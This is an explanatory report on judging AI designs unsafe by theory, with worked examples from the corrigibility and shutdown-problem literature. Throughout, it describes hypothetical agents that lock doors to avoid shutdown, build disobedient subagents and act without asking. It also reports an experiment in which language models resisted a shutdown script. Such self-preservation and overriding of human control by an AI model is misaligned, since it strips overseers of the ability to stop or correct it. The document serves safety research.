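# Rejecting AI designs on theoretical grounds, and how far the analyses can be trusted

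## What it means to reject an AI design by theory

Some researchers judge AI systems unsafe before anyone has built them. They reject a design by theory, which means they advise against it because a theorem or theoretical argument implies that it would lack a given safety property. A design here is a proposed architecture or training scheme described closely enough to analyse, and a safety property is a stated requirement on behaviour, such as letting people shut the system down.

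The following example is typical, though it is invented and its numbers are illustrative. A company proposes an office assistant that plans weeks ahead and always takes the action it calculates to have the highest expected value. The assistant has an off button. An analyst works out that it will have three options. If it leaves the button alone, someone will press it with probability 0.5. If it interferes, say by locking the office door, the probability falls to 0.1, and if it provokes people into pressing, the probability rises to 0.9. The assistant assigns a value of 10 to the future in which it keeps working and 4 to the future in which it shuts down. Leaving the button alone is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, interfering is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, and provoking is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, so the assistant would lock the door. The result depends little on the exact numbers.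 With value U for working, P for shutdown and a press of probability p, the expected value is U − p(U − P), which grows as p shrinks whenever U exceeds P. The company drops the design because of this analysis, without ever building a prototype.

The arithmetic is a simplified version of a result in Thornley (2024). *The Shutdown Problem* proves three theorems about designing an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The First Theorem shows that an agent that meets certain conditions and prefers the button unpressed will reliably try to prevent the press, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause the press. Thornley offered the theorems as a guide to which conditions a safe agent would have to violate.

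### Why anyone would rely on it

The alternative to rejecting a design by theory is to build the assistant and see what it does, which is usually better for a weak system. But some failures cannot be tested safely. If an analyst correctly predicts that an agent will disable its off switch, and the agent is able to do so during a trial, the testers can no longer switch it off. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, urged that governance frameworks "address the prospect of AI systems that cannot be safely tested".

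By contrast, any test harmless enough to run is open to the objection that its results are weak evidence about catastrophic situations. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, raises this objection to the result because nothing in the task could have caused significant harm.

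A system can also pass its tests and then do something no tester thought of. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, describe an experiment by Bird and Layzell, who used a genetic algorithm (a program that improves candidate solutions by variation and selection) to make an oscillator. The algorithm turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. It would never have found that solution on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that, for machines smarter than people, even extensive testing is not enough without a formal understanding of why the system should behave well. *Mathematics for Safe AI*, a 2023 paper for the British public research funder ARIA, likewise calls empirical testing "insufficiently reliable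 for certification" and turns to mathematical proof.

The practice grew out of work on idealised agents. Theorists define these agents by what they maximise rather than by how to train them, and usually assume unlimited computation. The best-known example is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter described in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its observations, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run it exactly, so it serves as a mathematical ideal of an agent that learns and acts in an unknown world.

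People can still reason about an agent that nobody can run, and Soares and Fallenstein give a small example of rejecting a design this way. They examined a measure of intelligence, built on the same problem, that scores agents by the reward they collect, which depends on what they observe. They argued that the highest-scoring agents would probably seize control of their own observation channel and neglect the features of the world that the reward was supposed to track.

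Soares and Fallenstein both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and their report set out the institute's agenda of "highly reliable agent designs". The aim was a theory of agents that reason well and behave as intended, even in situations their programmers didn't foresee. Its topics were how an agent inside the world should model that world, how it should choose, how it should handle logical facts it hasn't had time to prove, and how it could trust a successor smarter than itself. Soares and Fallenstein compared the work to Claude Shannon's 1950 account of chess as a search through a tree of moves. No machine could build the whole tree, but without that idea nobody could have explained why a practical chess program should work.

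Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, found four arguments for research on highly reliable agent designs. The most modest is that the research yields some useful understanding. A stronger one is that nobody can align advanced AI while still confused about what an agent is. The third is that a theory might be good enough to build at least one safe system from the ground up, and the fourth is that it might be good enough to predict any system that anyone builds. Rejecting other people's designs as a general practice depends on the fourth, by far the most demanding, and requires a theory precise enough to support several steps of inference. Daniel Dewey, who assessed the research agenda for a funder, doubted that early advanced systems would be understandable in its terms at all.

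### The five links

The argument from the company's proposal to the decision to drop it depends on five links. First, the analyst replaces the design with a formal model, a mathematical object that stands for the system and its surroundings. Second, the analyst replaces the intended property with a formal one. Third, the side-conditions, which are the assumptions a theorem needs in order to apply, must be true. Fourth, the derivation must be correct. Fifth, the result must carry over from the model to a system that somebody builds, which this report calls transfer.

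MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, is a good test case for the choice of formal model. Thornley models an agent as having beliefs about the results of each action, including what happens to its shutdown button, and preferences among those results. MuZero almost certainly has no representation of the fact that people could switch it off, and it couldn't stop them, so whether it shuts down depends only on what they want. An analyst who modelled it as an agent aware of its button would reject a harmless program.

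The intended property can be formalized wrongly just as easily, because "accepts shutdown" has several formal definitions, and an agent can satisfy the loosest while failing the strictest. In *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024), an agent counts as not resisting if it eventually reaches a shutdown state. It may delay, and may even interfere with the decision to shut it down, so long as it shuts down later. Carey and Everitt's stricter definition, "shutdown instructability", rules this out. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets a still stronger requirement, that a system cooperate with any intervention its creators regard as corrective, including changes to its preferences as well as shutdown.

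Side-conditions are where a reader in a hurry loses most. *Human Control* (2023) contains a reassuring proposition about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a scheme in which a machine treats human preferences as unknown and learns them from what people do. The scheme is "shutdown aligned", in the paper's term, if four things hold. The agent must be able to infer a hidden variable of the model from its observations, it must be able to bring about its own shutdown, the human must never ask for shutdown when it isn't needed, and the agent must know what the human has observed. One mistaken request from a tired operator and the proposition no longer applies. (It doesn't follow that the agent would then misbehave. The proposition is simply silent.)

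Thornley's First Theorem also has side-conditions. One is that the agent cares only about the consequences of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. Thorstad disputes this condition, though not the proof, in the case that matters most, when a person has asked the agent to stop. Thorstad argues that an agent that cares about human wishes would not then rank obeying and defying as equally good.

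The derivation is usually the most reliable of the five, but it can still be wrong. The essay *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* calls proofs "empirically unreliable", since mathematicians do publish wrong ones, and treats their error rate as a limit on how much confidence any proof can give. A proof assistant, software that checks each step of a formal proof, can raise that limit, but it can't check whether the model resembles anything real.

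Transfer, the step from a model to real agents, is the hardest link to see because it is often implied by a single verb. In an abstract of April 2024, Thornley wrote that the theorems "show" that agents meeting innocuous-seeming conditions will often manipulate the button. In the version accepted by *Philosophical Studies*, they "suggest" it. "Suggest" is more accurate, because a proof establishes only what happens in the model, and a claim about agents that people will build needs a separate argument. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a work of legal scholarship, reports resistance to shutdown as "a predicted property of sufficiently goal-directed systems". That prediction is the useful part for someone deciding what to regulate, but no theorem establishes it.

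### Four verdicts that sound alike

The claim that a design is unsafe in theory can mean at least four different things. Let D be a class of designs, E a set of environments, and S(d, e) the statement that design d keeps the safety property in environment e.

- No design of this class has the property: for every d in D there is some e in E where S(d, e) is false. Example: no agent that meets the conditions of Thornley's First Theorem and prefers its button unpressed will leave the button alone.
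- This design fails in some environment: for the given d there is some e in E where S(d, e) is false. Example: the company's assistant locks the door in an office where it can reach the lock.
- Most designs of this class fail: on a stated way of counting, the members of D that lack the property outnumber the rest. Example: Alexander Turner and colleagues' result, which *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines, that policies with the best long-run average reward "tend to avoid shutdown".
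- Nobody can verify whether the property holds: no available proof establishes S(d, e) for every e, although it may be true. Example: an agent that relies on formal logic cannot prove that a successor using the same logic is free of contradiction, a difficulty that Soares and Fallenstein call the Löbian obstacle.

A tendency result, which is a claim about "most designs", is only as reliable as its way of counting them. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training, and constructed a setting in which most of those functions favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad accepts their mathematics but rejects the assumption that those functions are equally likely. He points out that a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino one either, even if no albino snake appeared in its training.

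A worst-case result shows that a design fails in at least one environment, but not how common failures are. A designer would like to guarantee "for every e in E, S(d, e)". The negation is "for some e in E, not S(d, e)", so a single failing environment refutes the guarantee. Suppose that E holds a million environments and the design fails in one. If each use of the system draws an environment at random, with equal chances, the risk per use is one in a million. But if the failing environment is the ordinary office that the company sells to, the same counterexample means that failure is close to certain. Rarity is also little comfort when the system itself searches for unusual solutions, as the oscillator did.

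The counterexample also does not apply to a repaired design. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of defection, and noted that the AI would try to take control of the detonator or the person. He proposed making the AI indifferent to the outcome. In the office case, that means adding 6 to the value the assistant puts on shutdown. Working and shutting down are then worth 10 each, so all three options are worth 10, and the assistant has no reason to lock the door. The original proof remains valid for the assistant without this change.

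Repaired designs can also fail. If keeping the button in working order lowers the outcome's value to the indifferent assistant by 0.1 (again an illustrative number), then maintenance is worth 9.9 and neglect is worth 10, so the assistant lets the button stop working. Soares and Fallenstein called utility indifference a partial solution. MIRI's *New paper* (2014), which announced the *Corrigibility* paper, reported more broadly that none of the proposals examined had "yet been demonstrated to satisfy all of our intuitive desiderata". That describes what researchers had proved by then, though it is easy to misremember as an impossibility theorem. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) presented another design and argued that it meets a full list of such requirements, assuming that the agent's ordinary reward contains no explicit incentive concerning the button.

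A verdict on a whole class of designs applies more widely than a verdict on a single design, because a repaired design that stays in the class also fails. Thornley points out that we can be no more confident that an agent will leave its shutdown button alone than we are that it violates at least one of the theorems' conditions. We can therefore ask anyone who proposes a repair which condition it violates.

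### Two kinds of error

A false rejection discards a design that would have had the safety property, and a false acceptance keeps one that lacks it. Worley (2018), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, considers false acceptance far worse. (His "false positive" is a scheme that people trust but that fails, so it corresponds to a false acceptance.) If advanced AI ends either in great success or in catastrophe, with little in between, then wrongly dismissing a good scheme delays progress somewhat, while wrongly trusting a bad one could lead to catastrophe. Worley concludes that researchers should tolerate more false rejections to get fewer false acceptances.

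That holds only if delay is the main harm of a false rejection, and it may not be. Thorstad points out that developers also give up performance for safety. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, so that they would have no motive to avoid shutdown. In Thorstad's example, pressing a button extends a run from two steps to five and brings more coins within reach. A fully neutral agent still takes the short run half the time, however many coins the long one offers. If the theorems that prompted the remedy don't describe real systems, developers gave up that performance for nothing. Thornley worries that if the only shutdownable agents are useless, some companies will build useful ones that nobody can shut down. A false rejection can therefore lead companies to choose a worse design.

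Proofs of safety also go wrong for different reasons than proofs of failure. A proof of safety covers every environment in the model, so it goes wrong when the model leaves something out. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) recounts that Michael Rabin proved in 1979 that an attacker could invert his encryption system only by factoring a large number, and that cryptographers called such systems "provably secure". But the proof doesn't cover a thief who copies the message before it is encrypted. A commenter on *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* makes the general point that proving software threatens nothing else in the world requires first specifying every way the world could be harmed.

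A proof of failure needs only one environment, so leaving others out of the model weakens it much less than it weakens a proof of safety. But that environment may be impossible in practice, or may depend on a power that the real system would lack. Adding impossible environments to the model therefore makes failure easier to prove without showing that the real system would fail. It also makes safety harder to prove, though any proof that succeeds still covers the real environments. Similarly, a definition that is too loose, such as one that only requires the system to shut down eventually, leads to false acceptance, while one that is too strict leads to false rejection.

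Safety arguments that combine many pieces of evidence can also fail when those pieces share an undetected error. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers a future in which AI agents do most of the research on whether the next AI is safe. Even if no agent sabotages the work, the agents' errors may be harder to spot than human ones, and the same error can recur unnoticed across a very large number of findings that look independent. People could then believe that a badly misaligned system is safe.

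## Turning a design and a safety property into mathematics

The verdict on a design depends heavily on which formal model and property the analyst chooses. For example, researchers have formalised corrigibility, the property of accepting correction and shutdown, in at least six ways since 2015.

### Five requirements and a compensation formula

Soares and colleagues started from an informal description of corrigibility. A corrigible system cooperates with correction, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, repairs its safety measures when they break (or at least reports the damage), and builds other agents only if those are corrigible too. They thought failing to produce such a system was "sufficient reason to give up on a project, approach, or methodology".

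To prove anything they needed a narrower target, so they took the case of a shutdown button and an agent that maximises a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number. They listed five requirements for that function:

1. It gives the agent reason to shut down when somebody presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
3. It gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or to get others to press it.
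4. It gives the agent reason to build subagents and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent pursues its normal goal.

Repairing a broken button is no longer on the list, and neither is honesty about matters unrelated to shutdown.

In their model the agent acts once, observes whether anyone has pressed the button, and acts again. The obvious utility function scores the normal goal if nobody presses the button and assigns a fixed value to shutting down if somebody does. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent has reason to prevent the press if that value is too low, as with the office assistant and its locked door, and reason to cause the press if it is too high. In the second case, an agent that can't reach its own button might deliberately cause harm so that people will press it.

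Utility indifference, Armstrong's idea, replaces the fixed payment with one that adjusts to whatever the agent does. Let N be the score for the normal goal and S the score for shutting down properly. For each first action a, the agent receives this compensation if somebody presses the button:

f(a) = E[N, if nobody presses, after a] − E[S, if somebody presses, after a]

Here E is the expected value. Adding f(a) to S makes the pressed future worth exactly as much as the unpressed one, whatever a is. The agent still shuts down on command, because f(a) doesn't depend on what it does after the press. It also won't give up any of its normal goal to change the chance of a press.

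The compensation makes every action worth what it would be worth if nobody pressed the button, so the agent plans as though nobody ever will. Suppose it writes control software for its building machines. Software that ignores shutdown commands scores 10 on the normal goal, and software that obeys them scores 9.9 because obedience takes extra work (the numbers are illustrative). If somebody presses the button, the disobedient machines keep running and score −1,000, while the obedient ones halt and score 0. The compensation is therefore 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010 for the disobedient machines and 9.9 − 0 = 9.9 for the obedient ones. With it added, the disobedient machines are worth 10 and the obedient ones 9.9 even when somebody presses the button, so the agent builds the disobedient machines, which breaks requirement 4.

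Soares and colleagues found another failure using a coin toss. The agent scores 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected score from just watching the toss is 5. But it can also build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected score given no press is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, which violates requirement 3. In a richer setting, the same reasoning would lead it to take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown in all but the best outcomes.

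Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the problem with the coin. The problem with the machines was harder, partly because of the requirements themselves. If requirement 5 means that the agent acts exactly like a pursuer of its normal goal until somebody presses the button, then it can't also spend effort on keeping its machines obedient. Somebody has to specify how much effort is appropriate. Allowing any amount won't work, because the agent might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down. (Armstrong's own version avoids the failure with the machines, but its agents act on false beliefs.) Soares and colleagues concluded that possibly no simple combination of this form would work.

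*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* points out that these results follow from maximising expected utility and don't depend on anything specific to shutdown. A designer who wants a different result can therefore change what the agent maximises or how it chooses. Soares and colleagues briefly considered making the agent uncertain about its own goal, but dismissed the idea. Their example was an agent built to maximise people's inner satisfaction, which would be eager to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them.

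### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) took the uncertain agent more seriously in *The Off-Switch Game* and got a much better result. Their robot aims to maximise the human's utility but doesn't know exactly what that is. The human presses the switch when she thinks the robot's plan is bad for her, so a press gives the robot evidence about her utility.

The robot moves first and has three options. It can act immediately, bypassing the human, which is worth U to her. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait. She then either lets it proceed, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

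If the robot doesn't wait, the most it can expect is the larger of E[U] and 0. If it waits, a faultless human allows the action exactly when U is not negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. This is at least E[U], because the human replaces every loss with 0, and it is also at least 0. Waiting is therefore never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better than both if the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.

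For example, an action might be worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting then has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2, and switching off has a value of 0. Waiting for a human who never errs has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human allows the action if it is good and switches the robot off if it is bad. The robot therefore waits.

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e. She lets a good action through with probability 1 − e, which contributes 6(1 − e), and a bad one with probability e, which contributes −4e. Waiting is therefore worth 6 − 10e, which is at least 2 only when e is at most 0.4. If e is above 0.4, the robot acts without asking.

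A more confident robot tolerates fewer human mistakes. With the same payoffs and a probability p of at least 0.5 that the action is good, acting is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10p − 10e, where e is the probability that the human is wrong. The robot therefore defers only if e is at most 1 − p, the robot's estimate of its own chance of being wrong.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a faultless human | Highest error rate at which it defers |
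|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The last row is an instance of a corollary Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved, that a robot certain of the human's preferences has reason to defer only if the human never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that, when the human is imperfect, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. The table shows that uncertainty isn't sufficient, since a robot with confidence 0.95 still acts alone if the human errs one time in ten.

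The favorable result depends on how the model represents the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analyzed the case where she is an ordinary part of the environment, so that her pressing the off switch is a random event unrelated to the action's value. Waiting then gives the robot the action's expected value some of the time and 0 the rest, which is never better than the better of acting and switching off. At best the robot is indifferent between waiting and the better of those two options, much as in the 2015 paper.

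They didn't think a robot should always defer. For example, they thought it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool to offer the child an off switch. A designer can't just make the robot more uncertain either, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless to them. They also acknowledged that the human in their model is the robot's only source of information about U. A robot with another source might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

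Some of the original results on the off-switch game assumed that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and that human mistakes follow a particular formula. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) called these "typically not realistic assumptions" and solved the game for any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes. It found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

### A wrong sign and a misheard answer

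The robot in the off-switch game may be uncertain about U, but its uncertainty is of the right kind, because the probabilities it assigns are correct. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, allowed for a programming error. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the scheme described earlier.)

In Carey's game, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human and a safe one is worth 1. Only the human knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The robot has the correct formula nine times in ten. Otherwise it has a sign error and calculates 2 + 52θ, which makes the risky action appear to be worth 2 or 54. The faulty robot therefore takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. She loses 50 in the 5 per cent of cases where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which takes 2.5 off the game's expected value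 and makes it negative.

Letting the human order a shutdown doesn't help, because the robot treats the order as information about θ, and under the wrong formula continuing looks better than stopping for both values of θ. The off-switch game theorem is still correct, but it assumes that the robot has sound beliefs about U, which this robot lacks.

Carey then hard-coded the robot to stop when told. The human can now order the safe action and then shutdown, which yields 1 if the robot is sound and 0 if it is faulty, so the expected value is 0.9. But a faulty robot will avoid the point where the command works if it can find a route around it. A large reward for shutting down doesn't solve this, because a sound robot would also shut down and do nothing useful. A simple form of utility indifference works if avoiding the button leaves the robot slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding it leaves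 the robot slightly better off, for example because the button's parts are useful for something else.

Carey chose the 10 per cent figure for the example, so it doesn't show how often programmers make such errors. Carey accordingly concluded only that the earlier theorems were "no substitute for a working shutdown button", without rejecting robots that learn human values. Carey proposed a small module, simple enough to verify, that could override the rest of the system. The robot would also need a reason to keep the module. Carey thought it quite feasible to describe such a system within the same framework.

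A robot with no programming errors can also decline to ask. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant, Rob, that is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking is worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with all values equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. There is a 90 per cent chance that Alice wants the hotel, and in those cases it is worth 45 on average. If she always answers correctly, asking is therefore worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

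But suppose that her answer misrepresents her preference with probability e, perhaps because the line is noisy or she is deceiving herself. Asking is then worth 0.9(1 − e) × 45 − 0.1e × 5, or 40.5 − 41e. Once e passes about 1.2 per cent, Rob books without asking. A robot in the table with the same 90 per cent confidence would tolerate errors up to 10 per cent. Rob tolerates far fewer because an unwanted booking loses only 5 on average, while cancelling a wanted one loses 45.

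Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likened deferring to gathering free information, which never makes an ideal decision-maker worse off in expectation. Neth showed that the comparison fails here, because deferring also requires Rob to obey. At an error rate of 2 per cent, hearing Alice's answer and then deciding for himself is worth 40 to Rob, who would ignore the answer. Having to obey it is worth a little less.

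The theorem about the value of free information assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Neth notes that agents especially concerned with worst cases can prefer not to have free information, and that exact updating is too hard to compute in general. Anyone who wants to prove that AI will defer must therefore choose between strong assumptions, which yield a guarantee but may not describe the agents that people build, and weaker ones, which cover more agents but prove less.

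Neth's examples show that Rob isn't guaranteed to defer. They don't show that refusals would be common, though he argues that misleading signals are widespread enough to make refusal a substantial risk. His more damaging point is that such signals undermine the purpose of the game, which was to use uncertainty about human preferences to spare designers from having to specify them correctly. If signals can mislead, whether Rob defers depends on its initial beliefs, and specifying those correctly is presumably just as hard.

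### An agent with gaps in its preferences

Thornley models neither a human who gives information nor a robot that learns from her. His First Theorem applies only if the agent has a preference about whether the button is pressed. He uses the Second Theorem to explain why a useful agent will often have such a preference.

Its crucial assumption is Completeness, meaning that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. In Thornley's example, an agent can discover from 0 to 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and it always prefers more facts to fewer within runs of the same length. Suppose it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short run and 3 in a long one. Since it prefers 4 facts in a long run to 3 in a long run, it must also prefer 4 in a long run to 3 in a short one. The agent can therefore be indifferent between each short run and at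 most one long run, which allows indifference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs of a short run and a long run. In the other 30 or more, it has a preference that may give it a reason to interfere with the button.

By the Third Theorem, a patient agent will even make sacrifices to interfere. Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts at the next step than 50 now. If a shutdown would prevent the later discovery, the agent will give up the 50 facts to stop the shutdown.

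Thornley proposes dropping Completeness. An agent may then have a preferential gap between two options, which means that it prefers neither but isn't indifferent either. An agent that is indifferent between a short run and a long one will prefer the long one if one extra fact is added to it, but an agent with a gap may still have no preference. An agent could therefore care about discovering more facts within runs of a given length and have no preference between any short run and any long one. The Second Theorem rules out this combination for agents with complete preferences.

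In the 2024 paper Thornley said only that he was exploring this idea. The First and Second Theorems don't show whether such an agent will interfere with its button. An agent that prefers neither of two actions might take either, so proving that it will leave the button alone requires a further rule about how it chooses. Escaping the theorems may also not be enough. Thornley notes that utility indifference agents, which use Armstrong's compensation, escape them too, because their preferences between two options can depend on what else is available. Soares and colleagues still found those agents unsatisfactory.

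*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines ideas from both approaches. It treats the shutdown problem as a special case of a game in which a machine assists a human, and attaches to each action an instruction to shut down or carry on. One requirement is that, when the right instruction is to shut down, blocking it is always worse for the machine than some alternative. Non-Archimedean utilities rank some values so far above others that no amount of a lower value can make up for a loss of a higher one.

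### Definitions that make success provable

A ranking of that kind is also central to the most ambitious recent positive result, Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025). It starts from a version of the off-switch game in which neither side sees the whole situation. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) had shown that it is harder to get the assistant to defer in this version. By Nayebi's account of that result, giving the human more information can make the assistant less willing to wait, because the proposal to act itself conveys information.

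Nayebi's solution is to reward waiting directly. The assistant's total score has five parts, in order of priority:

- deference, which is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting alone or switching itself off;
- keeping the off switch within reach;
- telling the truth;
- avoiding large or irreversible effects;
- doing the ordinary task.

The weights on these parts are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for a failure to wait. For example, if a robot is certain its action is worth +10 and the human is wrong half the time, then in the original game acting is worth 10 and waiting 5, so the robot acts. With an illustrative weight of 50 on deference and 1 on the task, acting scores −50 + 10 = −40 and waiting scores 50 + 5 = 55, so the robot waits. It would wait whatever it believed about the human. Nayebi proved that in a single round every optimal assistant waits whenever it can,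 keeps the switch working and tells the truth.

The same rule makes the self-driving car defer to the toddler. Nayebi proved that a policy can be corrigible without being beneficial, and vice versa. To show that this assistant does no net harm, he needs two more assumptions. The human must switch it off whenever her information suggests that acting is worse than stopping, and stopping must not be harmful on average. A toddler doesn't meet the first condition, and stopping a car in fast traffic may not meet the second.

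Nayebi also proved that an agent maximising a single stream of reward cannot meet all five of the 2015 requirements in every environment of a certain class. This result and the one for the single-round game involve different environments as well as different agents, so together they don't prove that five separate values succeed where one fails. The environments in the negative result include an action that permanently replaces the agent's reward with a constant more than twice as large as any ordinary reward. The single-round game offers only acting, waiting and switching off, and the assistant there adds its five scores into one number.

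Soares and colleagues had already objected to designs of this general kind. They argued that if an agent has a reason to deceive people and its designers add a penalty for deception, the agent will look for some exotic form of deception that the penalty doesn't cover. They compared the penalty to a refrigerating element added to a toaster that burns bread. The objection doesn't apply to the reward for waiting in Nayebi's single-round game, because waiting is one of three clearly labelled moves. But it does apply in a real system, where something must recognise whether the assistant has waited.

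Nayebi's further theorems address part of this. If the scores are learned imperfectly and the assistant plans imperfectly, the chance of failure in one round is at most a constant times the combined error. Another theorem extends the guarantee to many rounds and to assistants that create copies of themselves. Nayebi sees the remaining problem as the ordinary one of learning accurate scores from enough data. The theorems therefore help locate the risk, but the assurance they give depends on how accurate the learned scores are.

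*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) keeps the robot's need to infer what the human wants but changes the model of the human. Suppose the robot initially thinks it equally likely that a woman wants tea or that any drink will do (the example and its numbers are illustrative). If she wants tea, a mug is the only sensible choice, while if any drink will do, she is equally likely to fetch a mug or a glass. When she fetches a mug, the robot raises its probability for tea to 1/(1 + 0.5), or two thirds. One observation can't raise it any higher, even if she never makes a mistake. The paper proves that such a ceiling exists whenever the best actions for one goal are also among the best for another.

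The remedy is for the human to choose her actions partly to inform the robot, and for the robot to interpret them that way. If any drink will do, she fetches the glass, so when she fetches the mug, the robot can infer that she wants tea. The paper gives conditions under which such a pair can match an optimal joint strategy for the full, longer game. The remedy works only if people know that the machine is watching and choose their actions accordingly.

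*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* limits its proof that a safety layer works to a large set of "non-hostile universes". It warns that hostile universes may contain forces strong enough to break the layer.

### Checking a definition

Before following a proof, a reader can check whether the formal definition leaves out part of the property people wanted. Thornley notes that his agents need only shut down on request, while corrigible agents in the 2015 sense must also repair the button, allow changes to their design, and keep behaving this way as they modify themselves and build new agents. A proof that an agent is safe in Thornley's sense would therefore not show that it avoids building machines that ignore the button. Nayebi's single-round theorem also leaves out successors, which he covers only in the longer game.

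It also helps to try the definition on an obviously safe system. A household thermostat can't resist being unplugged, but it fails the informal 2015 definition of corrigibility because it doesn't tend to repair its own switch or report that the switch is broken. That definition suits powerful agents, but an analyst who applied it to simple devices would reject harmless ones.

A formal definition of safety should rule out obviously unsafe systems. *Human Control* says an agent "solves" a shutdown problem if the expected utility for the human isn't negative. An agent that ignores every command to stop can meet this definition. If, to use illustrative numbers, the human's utility is +1 in 99 cases out of 100 and −50 in the other, the expected utility is 0.99 − 0.5 = 0.49. The paper's stricter definition, shutdown instructability, requires obedience, so someone who wanted a working off switch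 would need that one.

People sometimes disagree about whether the test case itself is safe. In *Shutdown seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) defends a design whose aim is to be shut down, so that if it escaped human control it would turn itself off rather than harm anyone. The design deliberately breaks the third of the 2015 requirements. Soares and colleagues feared that such an agent would manipulate people into pressing the off-button, and Goldstein replies that an agent with access to the button would press it itself. The third requirement rules out both agents that harm people to get switched off and agents that switch themselves off without harming anyone, so breaking it doesn't show whether the design is dangerous.

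## The conditions a theorem needs in order to apply

A correct theorem can mislead people who overlook its conditions. For example, many readers took the power-seeking theorems as proof that advanced AI would resist shutdown and seize resources. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved a narrower result, about agents that act perfectly in a simple formal world. They warned in their conclusion that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power.

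### What the theorem proves

The formal model is a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a task in which an agent makes a series of choices. It has a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which determines the next state or the probabilities of the possible next states. A reward function assigns each state a number, which the agent receives each time it is in that state. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.5, a reward counts half as much as the same reward one step earlier, while at γ near 1 it counts almost as much. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy maximizes total discounted reward.

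In the following example, whose numbers are illustrative, an agent has two actions. Action A leads to the end state X. Action B leads to a junction where the agent can choose between two other end states, Y and Z. The agent stays in an end state for ever, and it is so patient that only the reward there matters. The rewards are 1, 2 and 3, in any of six orders:

| Reward at X | Reward at Y | Reward at Z | Best reward after B | Optimal action |
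|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | A |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | A |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | B |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | B |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | B |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | B |

B is optimal in four of the six orders because the highest reward is more likely to be in one of two places than in a single place.

B also leads to more power, in a technical sense. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

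V* is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the agent can no longer influence. E is an average over reward functions, and the factor in front converts the total to an amount per step. Averaged over the six orders, the power of X is 2 and the power of the junction is 16/6, or about 2.7. Power here means the ability to achieve many different goals, which needn't involve control over anyone.

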